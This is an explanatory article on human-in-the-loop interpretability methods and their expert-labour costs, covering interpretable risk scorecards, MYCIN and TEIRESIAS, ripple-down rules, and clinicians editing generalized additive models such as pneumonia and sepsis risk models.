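# Human-in-the-loop interpretability methods for machine learning and their scalability limits

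## What it means for a person to help make a model interpretable

In human-in-the-loop interpretability methods, people help make a machine learning model understandable. Machine learning fits a mathematical model to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. A hospital, for instance, can fit a model to past patients' records and use it to estimate a new patient's risk of death. Many models involve so much arithmetic that no one, including the engineers who built them, can follow how they arrive at an output. Researchers call these models black boxes. Interpretability researchers look for ways to understand black boxes or to build models that people can follow from the start.

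Software can do some of the work of making a model interpretable alone, but in human-in-the-loop methods a person does a substantial part of it. That person is usually a domain expert, such as a physician, who has professional knowledge of the field where the model is used, rather than a machine-learning engineer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that people ask for interpretability when an accuracy score leaves out something they care about. For example, a hospital cares whether a model would still be safe once physicians acted on its predictions, and accuracy on old records does not show this. Because experts' time is expensive, the practical question for every method is how many hours it takes and how that number changes as models grow.

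### Four jobs for a person

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), for example, presents scorecards that estimate an intensive care patient's risk of dying in hospital. One card uses 15 input variables, which are measured quantities such as age or temperature. The user looks up the points for each variable and adds them. An age over 80 adds 13 points, and mechanical ventilation adds 9. A total of 36 points corresponds to a risk of 3.1%, and 67 points to 50%.

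A person can first help by designing the model's form. Zhu and colleagues capped the number of variables and required the points for certain measurements to move in only one direction, so that a higher peak level of bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble, can never lower the estimated risk. An algorithm then searched for the best points and cut-offs within those limits. It returned many scorecards of about equal accuracy, from which physicians can pick the one that best fits their medical knowledge. The search used records from 30,238 patients and took at most two hours on a laptop. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Their 15-variable card scored 0.836, against 0.795 for SAPS II, an established hospital score with 17 variables. On patients from a separate database, the results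 were closer, at 0.859 and 0.844.

People can also mark the evidence for each correct answer in the training data, such as the sentences in a medical document that support a conclusion. For *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing models that give reasons, four medical professionals marked the evidence in 125 documents, taking an average of 31 minutes per document. Engineers can then train a model to rely on the marked words. *ER-Test* (2022) measured the effect of this training on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With one version of the training, the score rose from 76.2 to 79.0 out of 100 on familiar data, which was within the noise, and from 46.2 to 54.2 on an unfamiliar dataset. The benefit depended heavily on how the researchers computed which words the model relied on, and some versions did worse than ordinary training.

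A domain expert can also check and correct what a model has learned. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presented GAM Changer, an editor that plots each input variable's effect on the predicted risk as a curve. Physicians have used it on pneumonia and sepsis models to reshape curves that conflicted with clinical knowledge. The edits change the model directly, without retraining.

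The remaining job is to reverse-engineer a trained model whose form nobody constrained and whose workings are opaque. This work, mostly on neural networks, is called mechanistic interpretability.

### The parts of a neural network

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The mortality scorecard does almost the same thing, so it resembles a network with a single unit. A unit's output for a particular input is its activation. Engineers arrange units in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every input.

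During training, a computer adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers in the data. People write this procedure, but no one chooses the individual parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, not what they learn.

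Language models need two more terms. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold a list of numbers for each token. Most of them are transformers, a kind of network whose layers contain attention heads as well as ordinary units. An attention head computes how strongly each token should draw on other tokens in the text, and moves information between them accordingly. The ordinary units then work on each token separately. Both kinds of part add their output to a running total for the token:

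new total = old total + output of the attention heads + output of the units

Because the total is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual parts. Someone studying a network that estimates risk from physicians' notes might look for an attention head that connects a symptom to the word "no" in front of it, then switch that head off and see whether the prediction changes. Single units are often hard to interpret this way because many respond to several unrelated things, so much of the research looks for features, which are patterns that a network has learned to represent, often across many units.

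### Reading the model, or reading an account of it

The scorecard is interpretable by design because it shows a nurse the model's whole calculation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common example is a heat map that marks the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. Reverse-engineering also happens after training, but it examines the network's internal parts in more detail than a heat map does.

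Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a model's computation perfectly would be the model itself, and no one would need the original, so every separate explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it.

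Agreement on outputs is also a weak test of whether one model explains another. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both variables correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a second model could use race and still reproduce most of the predictions. It would be a false explanation of the original, which doesn't use race.

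The second model lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted content words would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

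Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement cannot measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This limits what a domain expert can contribute. A physician can judge whether a reason is medically sound, but only an experiment on the model can show whether the model used it. One such experiment is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes.

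The same test applies to models that are supposed to be interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg treated "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example was attention, which researchers had read as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. They also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable and called for a graded measure, so that a method could count as faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. This is a reasonable answer to Rudin's 90% argument, because an explanation that fails on a known tenth of cases is still usable on the rest. The problem arises when nobody can identify the cases where it fails.

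Rudin's advice to build interpretable models from the start holds up well for risk scores. Zhu and colleagues, including Rudin, found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the most accurate models they tried, but scorecards with at most 82 parameters came close to forests with about a million. Rudin's claim that simple models lose little accuracy is mainly about tables of meaningful variables. Deep learning has a large lead in image recognition, and although Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into those networks too, most networks now in use have little of it. People therefore depend on explanations produced after the fact, and researchers have not settled how to test whether those explanations are faithful to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different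 assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

### From an expert's remark to a changed model

Suppose a physician objects that the risk of death should never fall as kidney function gets worse. Someone has to turn that remark into mathematics. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, began with the formula for ordinary training:

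θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over every (x, y) in D

Here D is the dataset, x is one case and y is the right answer for it. θ is one complete setting of the parameters, Θ is the collection of settings the designer allows, and L is the loss on one case. Training returns θ̂, the allowed setting with the smallest total loss. A practitioner who wants a different model can therefore change the data, the loss or the allowed settings.

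Chen and colleagues combined each of these options with two scopes of feedback. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about how the model should behave, and observation-level feedback concerns particular cases.

| | Change the data | Change the loss | Change the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level feedback | Add rotated copies of images, because rotation should not affect the answer | Add a penalty for treating groups of people unequally | Edit the weights of a simple model directly |
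| Observation-level feedback | Label new cases or correct old labels | Mark which inputs should matter in each case, and penalise departures | Add or remove an input variable |

A practitioner can often build the same remark into a model in several ways. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it would serve. The practitioner can add or remove cases until the data show that pattern. The practitioner can also add a penalty to the loss, which becomes L′ = L + λR, where R measures how badly the model breaks the rule and λ sets how much that counts. A third option is to search only among models that obey the rule. Changing the data or adding a penalty makes violations less likely, while restricting the search excludes them. Zhu and colleagues restricted the search in this way to handle bilirubin.

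Some feedback is at first too vague to place in the table. Chen and colleagues describe a lawyer who has only "a general sense of what the model should not do". The practitioner then has to get more specific feedback, perhaps by asking the lawyer to compare pairs of cases. This takes time, and Chen and colleagues warn that professionals such as lawyers and regulators may not have enough time to label data on the scale some deep learning methods require.

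### Counting the hours

A simple formula makes the labour of different methods comparable:

human hours = items × time per item × judges per item × repetitions

The sepsis model that Wang and colleagues edited has 90 input variables. If two physicians each checked one risk curve per variable, at an assumed 5 minutes a curve, the work would take 90 × 5 × 2 = 900 minutes, or 15 hours. If the hospital retrained the model every quarter and the physicians rechecked every curve, the total would be 60 hours a year.

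Marking reasons in text takes longer. For *ERASER*, professionals spent 31 minutes on each of the 125 medical documents, with one professional per document, for a total of about 65 hours. For another of its datasets, three online workers each marked 199 documents at 21 minutes per document, for a total of about 209 hours. A general rule can sometimes replace case-by-case marks. *ER-Test* found that ready-made lists of emotionally loaded words worked about as well as marks on individual film reviews when the model was tested on unfamiliar review datasets, though the lists did worse on tests of specific language skills.

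Experts disagree, and no answer key exists to show which of them is right, so relying on one judge to save time is risky. When Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model, five of them thought the same rising stretch of a curve made sense. Two of those five flattened it anyway, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, found that combining several experts' judgements gave better labels than any one expert did. Disagreement was concentrated in borderline cases, so the study recommends sending only those to extra judges, which takes far less work than having everyone review everything.

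### Understanding the parts without the whole

After those 15 hours, the physicians have read every curve but may still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next patient. Lipton called a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. A model with 90 readable curves can be decomposable, but no physician can add up 90 curves at the bedside. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and even the 15-variable scorecard exceeds that. Decision trees and linear models are usually ranked as more interpretable than neural networks, but Lipton pointed out that a very deep tree, or a linear model with many inputs, may be less transparent by this standard than a compact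 neural network.

The meaning of one part of a model can also depend on the other parts. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A physician who looked only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccination, even though the weight is correct.

Some models add terms for pairs of variables, which makes checking harder. Ninety variables form 4,005 pairs. If a model had a term for each pair, the same two physicians would need a further 668 hours in total at 5 minutes a term, and they would still have examined the terms only one at a time.

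Neural networks are also difficult to interpret because several parts may do the same job. Barez and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds a block of units that retrieves facts about Paris. Experiments can confirm that the block affects the network's answers, but they do not show that the network has no other way to reach them. The researcher may therefore have explained the block correctly but only some of the network's behaviour.

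## Expert systems and the cost of writing rules by hand, 1970s to 1990s

Researchers began developing expert systems in the late 1960s. People wrote every rule in these programs, so nobody needed to reverse-engineer them. Each system stored a domain expert's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and a separate general procedure applied the rules to each case. Because most experts could not program, a second person interviewed them and put their knowledge into a form the computer could use. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering" for this work.

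MYCIN, the best-known medical expert system, came out of discussions between physicians and computer scientists at Stanford in 1972. It identified the bacteria that were probably causing a patient's blood infection and recommended antibiotics, often before the laboratory had finished its tests. MYCIN had 200 rules in its original version and almost 500 by 1978.

### One rule and its certainty factor

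Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical rule. If an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number that runs from −1, when the evidence has disproved a conclusion, to +1, when the conclusion is certain. The physicians supplied these numbers when the developers asked them how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held.

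The facts of a case had certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's example, the program holds the stain result at 1.0, the rod shape at 0.8 and the aerobic growth at 0.6. MYCIN took the lowest of these as its certainty that all three conditions held, and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

certainty of the conclusion = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined the two certainties, a and b, as a + b(1 − a). A second rule with a certainty of 0.5 would raise a certainty of 0.48 to 0.74. MYCIN treated a condition as false if its certainty was 0.2 or less, which spared the physician questions about remote possibilities.

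The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules with conclusions about identity and made each of their conditions a new goal. It prompted the physician for facts it could not work out from other rules, such as the stain result.

### Asking "why" and "how"

A physician could type WHY when MYCIN asked a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. After the first WHY, the program printed a later version of the Enterobacteriaceae rule. It listed the conditions it had already established and the one that remained, which was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. After a second WHY, it moved one step up the chain and printed the rule that would use the organism's family to find its identity.

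HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it. When the physician asked how MYCIN had established the organism's oxygen requirements, it cited Rule 27 and that rule's certainty factors. For the stain, it cited the physician's own answer to question 11.

MYCIN produced these answers from a record of the goals and rules it had used in that consultation, so they were faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. But *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN could only interpret WHY as a question about which rule needed the information. It could not explain why the rule itself was true.

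*Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers' retrospective, notes that the rule format did not distinguish a definition, such as that all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods, from a chance association, such as a hospital's having seen proportionally more *E. coli* infections in left-handed people. The developers also came to see that each certainty factor mixed the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving a disease untreated, so a physician reading "0.8" could not separate the two.

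### The blinded test of 1979

MYCIN's developers later added rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. An earlier evaluation on blood infections had given encouraging results, but it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments. For the meningitis test reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source of each prescription.

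A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from one county hospital. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from written summaries, and the researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries. Including the treatment the patient had received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each evaluator rated a prescription acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

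| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 of 10 | 0 |
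| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN outscored the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists than that it was better. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every treatable pathogen, but they were less selective than MYCIN and often gave several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough.

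The evaluators' disagreements kept everyone's scores down. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. Yu and colleagues kept the study to ten cases because of the time the evaluators needed, so expert hours limited how much the system could be tested as well as how it was built. The evaluators judged only prescriptions, so the study did not show whether reading MYCIN's explanations would have improved physicians' decisions. The developers never carried out the hospital trial they had planned, and they retired the infectious disease rules in 1978.

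### Tracing a wrong conclusion with TEIRESIAS

TEIRESIAS was a companion program that let an expert correct MYCIN's rules with less help from a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session in which MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely organisms. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other organisms are missing.

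TEIRESIAS first displayed Rule 184, which had produced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. One of the rule's conditions was that the organism's family was unknown. The expert said the rule was correct, but MYCIN should have been able to tell that the family was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marked the condition on which each had failed. One applied only to infections caught in hospital. The expert judged both rules correct, which meant that a rule was missing.

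The expert typed a new rule in English, and TEIRESIAS parsed it incorrectly, turning two conditions into four. After the expert fixed this, the program compared the rule with others on the same subject and found that most of them also included a condition about where the organism had entered the body. The expert agreed to add that condition. TEIRESIAS then reran the case with the stored answers, and all three errors had disappeared. Once MYCIN had determined the family, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the family to identify the two missing organisms.

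TEIRESIAS also prompted users for a brief reason for every change. Davis reports that MYCIN's experts had sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make very little sense.

The session shows how readable rules can turn a vague complaint into a narrow question. It is weaker evidence that physicians could maintain a system this way, because Davis created the error by deleting a working rule and, according to the program's log, also wrote the replacement. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account of how the team built MYCIN's rules, says that the infectious disease specialists never routinely used the full TEIRESIAS system.

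### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum argued in the late 1970s that getting knowledge out of experts and into programs was the bottleneck in building expert systems. Researchers at Stanford had run into this problem by 1970 in their work on DENDRAL, a program that determined the structure of chemical compounds.

Bennett and Engelmore (1981), in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, estimated how long two expert systems took to build. Both used EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's general machinery without its medical rules. SACON, which advised engineers on how to analyse structures such as aircraft wings, had 170 rules. Working out the knowledge took about two months of an expert's time, and implementing and testing it took about two more person-months. This came to roughly four hours per rule, excluding meetings and the initial formulation of the problem. They estimated about two hours for each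 further rule. CLOT, a prototype for diagnosing bleeding disorders, took about 60 person-hours for 60 rules. By then EMYCIN had better tools for entering rules. CLOT's knowledge also came from a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had refined it, so one hour per rule is probably too low for a system fit for use.

Typing in the rules was a small part of the work. An expert often had to put into words a rule that nobody had stated before. The knowledge engineer then entered it, reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until another error appeared. *Knowledge Engineering* adds that in MYCIN's early years much of the time was spent outside this cycle, changing the program so that it could handle new kinds of knowledge.

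The MYCIN team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. If that had been true, 500 rules would have taken about ten times as much work as 50. But some experts wanted to see similar rules before choosing a certainty factor, and they sometimes needed to know how the program would use the new rule. Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations and its meningitis rules, recalled that building a knowledge base was not a matter of writing rules and "dropping them into a pot".

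An example from *Major Lessons from This Work* shows why. Two rules each gave a certainty of 0.1 that the organism was *Streptococcus*. Together they gave 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, just under the threshold of 0.2, so MYCIN would not consider *Streptococcus* further. A third rule at 0.1 would raise the total to 0.271, above the threshold. An expert could therefore change the diagnosis by adding one rule, even if they considered all three very weak evidence.

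MYCIN could also count what was really one piece of evidence several times. Its developers wanted several rules to lead to the same conclusion so that the program could cope when a test result was missing, but when all the results were available, those rules could each count the same evidence. Software could find rules that contradicted or duplicated each other in form, but physicians had to notice when two findings had the same medical cause. The exact certainty factors mattered less, because the team found that changing one from 0.7 to 0.8 generally made little difference and that experts needed only four or five levels of certainty.

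### Ripple-down rules and PEIRS

*Ripple down rules* proposed that the program use each piece of knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it, so that corrections would not interfere with one another.

Suppose a laboratory system has a rule that a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone suggests an underactive thyroid. The rule fires for a patient who already takes thyroid hormone, and the pathologist thinks the report should say that the dose may be too low. In an ordinary rule base, the pathologist would have to edit the rule or add a competing one, and then check what else had changed. With ripple-down rules, the pathologist attaches an exception to the rule that gave the wrong comment:

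- If thyroid-stimulating hormone is high, report a possible underactive thyroid.
  - Except if the patient takes thyroid hormone, in which case report that the dose may be too low.

The program checks the exception only when the rule above it has fired. It also stores the case that led to the original rule, and the pathologist must pick a condition that is true of the new case and false of the old one, so the old case keeps its correct comment.

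PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, used this method to add comments to chemical pathology reports. In nine months of operation it acquired more than 950 rules, about five per working day, for thyroid tests, blood gases and other groups of tests. One staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of routine duties and needed no programming skills. At SACON's rate of two hours for each further rule, 950 rules would have taken 1,900 hours, more than a full-time job for those nine months.

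Pacific Knowledge Systems, an Australian company, later sold software based on the method. Its *About RippleDown* puts the time to build a rule at one minute, against an industry average of two to five rules a day, and mentions customers with tens of thousands of rules. These are a vendor's figures, and the minute is unlikely to include the time spent finding the error. Bennett and Engelmore's estimates cover working out the knowledge and testing it, so the two sets of figures cover different amounts of work. Even so, PEIRS is good evidence that expert labour can scale when each correction stays local, because the pathologist could add a 900th rule without reviewing the other 899.

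Laboratory reports suit this approach unusually well because each one contains a limited set of measurements, and a pathologist can tell quickly whether a comment is wrong. MYCIN, by contrast, had to build long chains of intermediate conclusions about organisms and drugs. Keeping corrections local can create repeated work, because an exception works only below the rule it corrects. If the same mistake appears under several rules, the pathologist has to correct it several times. Someone must also keep reading the reports, since an error that nobody notices never leads to a new rule.

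### From written rules to fitted parameters

*Knowledge Engineering* also mentioned avoiding the bottleneck by learning from large collections of recorded cases, such as hospital records. Statistical learning automated the step that had taken the most expert time. MYCIN's physicians had to state which findings pointed to the Enterobacteriaceae and how strongly. A learning algorithm can estimate the same relationship from past patients whose organisms a laboratory has identified. People still have to choose what to record and supply the correct answers, but an expert no longer has to set each of the model's parameters.

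Some learned models are easier to read than others. A physician can still follow the conditions in a small decision tree, and from the 1990s clinicians could read and correct some risk models that computers had learned from patient records. But no expert chose the fitted numbers in these models, so no one can give the reasoning behind them. The numbers reflect whatever patterns reduced the training loss, which can include patterns that a physician would have rejected as accidents of one hospital's records.

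Neural networks usually lose the named intermediate steps as well. In MYCIN, "the family of the organism" was an explicit conclusion that some rules produced and others used. A network that predicts the organism directly from test results may have no unit that represents the family. If it wrongly predicts *Pseudomonas*, the physician has no equivalent of Rule 184 to inspect. The usual remedy is to add or relabel cases and retrain the network, which can also change its answers for patients it had diagnosed correctly.

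## Clinicians read and correct additive risk models, from the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, a research project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tried several kinds of machine learning on the records of pneumonia patients, about a tenth of whom had died. It aimed to predict each patient's risk of death early enough for a hospital to admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, who had worked on the project, describes it with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

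One method produced if-then rules, including one that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model fitted to these records estimates the risk of death given the care that patients received. The project needed to estimate the risk before anyone had decided on care, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home.

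The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Researchers usually score such models by AUC (area under the curve), on which guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight and adds up the results. On another dataset the gap was about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the asthma weight and change it.

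The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern because a simpler method had found it in the same data, but nobody had found it inside the networks themselves. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed removing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network could have learned to recommend sending them home too. Caruana (2017) later generalized from this case that even a model with an AUC of 0.95 on a million patients is unsafe to use until an expert can understand and edit it.

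### Adding up curves

Logistic regression is easy to correct, but it is rigid. With one weight for age, each extra year has to change the risk score by the same amount. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(y) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is the predicted probability of death, β0 is a constant, and each f_j is a shape function, the curve for one input variable x_j. For yes-or-no outcomes, g converts the probability into log odds:

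g(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or log odds of about −2.2. The software centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, so a height above zero means more risk than average.

In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more. Suppose an 86-year-old has such a fever and every other curve is at zero for this patient:

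log odds = −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a risk of about 30%

Adding one point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting risk. It raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%.

Some effects depend on two variables at once. Among patients without cancer, the predicted risk rose with age, while among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. Two separate curves cannot express this, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of variables, which a physician can read as heat maps:

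g(y) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The training algorithm builds the curves from very small decision trees. Each tree uses one variable and corrects a little of the remaining error, and a variable's curve is the sum of its trees. The algorithm then ranks the possible pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they could remove. The pneumonia data had 46 variables and 1,035 pairs. The final model had 56 terms, one for each variable and 10 for pairs. Models built with the best-known software of this kind are called explainable boosting machines.

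These models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones they were compared with. On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.853 for the additive model, 0.845 for a random forest and 0.850 for XGBoost, which also combines many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues (2015) had found similar results, with 0.858 for the additive model with pairwise terms and 0.843 for logistic regression. However, the neural networks of the 1990s had led by only 0.02 on this dataset, and the 2015 study did not retest the dataset on which the gap had been large.

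Fitting curves to the raw values also meant that experts no longer had to divide continuous variables into ranges. Physicians had done this by hand for the original project, splitting age, for example, into ten bands from 18–39 to 89 and over. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on those ranges instead of the raw values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Faults that nobody was looking for

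The 2015 model had also learned the asthma pattern. Its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, which nobody in the 1990s project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and intensive treatment, and recommended investigating before editing the curves. These findings are the best argument for reading the whole model, because the 1990s researchers could have tested the networks for the asthma pattern once they knew about it, but would not have known to test for chest pain.

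The heart rate curve also revealed a problem in the data. Predicted risk barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset recorded a rate of 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate staff had considered normal or had not measured. If a hospital had entered a real heart rate of 70, the model would have used a part of the curve that was not based on any patients' data.

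Other details are harder to judge, such as the jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and the second could be a difference in how physicians treat the very old or an accident of the sample. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and plotted how much each curve varied. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) derived confidence intervals for the curves that don't require this repeated refitting. Such intervals can show that a bump is probably noise, but they would not have helped with the asthma pattern, which was not noise.

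### Editing a sepsis model

Wang and colleagues describe a session in which a physician used GAM Changer to edit a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and discussed each edit with three researchers on a video call. The model was built from the records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. Seven of its variables were continuous, such as temperature and blood pressure. The other 83 were binary, and each recorded whether a word such as "fever" or "fall" appeared in the short note on why the child had come to hospital.

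The temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, as the physician expected, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of sepsis. The physician changed three parts of it:

| Temperature | Fitted curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 96°F (35.6°C) | A peak in risk | Drew a straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| 103–104°F (39.4–40°C) | A dip in a high plateau | Flattened the curve | Physicians may have delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked |
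| 104–105.5°F (40–40.8°C) | Several small dips | Made the curve never fall | A very sick child could miss care by landing in a dip |

For the last edit, the software found the never-falling curve closest to the original, giving more weight to temperatures with more patients. The physician preferred this tool to a straight line for the breathing-rate curve too. That choice also took medical knowledge, because a straight line would have erased a plateau at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need treatment for sepsis.

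Some edits reflected a judgment about which errors do more harm. The fitted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where the sample had few children and many readings were probably faulty. The physician raised the risk there because treating a faulty reading as high risk causes a false alarm, while dismissing a real one could miss a child with sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm in that setting.

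These edits are hard to evaluate because the model was trained to predict whether a child had received treatment for sepsis. The original curves therefore reflect what physicians did in the past, including any delays. The edits move them towards one physician's beliefs about the disease, so agreement with the old records cannot show whether the model has improved. Overall accuracy also barely changes with such edits. When the team raised the risk for pneumonia patients over 100 to match slightly younger patients, accuracy fell by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients affected, two became false alarms. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, which would be a much better test.

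### The study with seven data scientists

The seven data scientists who edited the loan model for Wang and colleagues each spent about an hour with GAM Changer. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.1 for ease of use, and all of them gave it a 7 for enjoyment. All seven had seen curves in their own work that contradicted what they knew. Two had to remove such curves because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and an explanation based on such a curve makes no sense to the applicant.

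They usually fixed the problem by dropping the variable, or by training many models and keeping one with acceptable curves. Both remedies were cruder than using an editing tool, but one participant still preferred retraining because it seemed more objective than editing by hand. Another worried that anyone with the tool could insert whatever relationship they liked.

The study is good evidence only that people who already work with additive models can operate the editor. The participants had answered an advertisement on the message board of a software library for such models, and their task list specified which curves to change and sometimes in which direction. Nobody measured whether the edited models led to better decisions. People could even give high ratings while making worse judgements, if they trust a model too much because they can read it. Other researchers have tested for this overtrust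 in experiments.

### Edits that make a model worse

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, show how much accuracy a model can lose when an expert corrects it. Their model used five variables and data from 7,291 sites to predict where the ground had slid sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. It assigned a lower risk to places with very shallow groundwater, and an even lower risk where the shaking was also strong. Engineers expect the risk to be higher in both cases.

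Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater depth and shaking with smooth ones that ran in the expected direction, and turned the curve for distance from a river into a single step. They also overwrote the parts of three pairwise terms that departed most from the new curves. On test sites, accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong.

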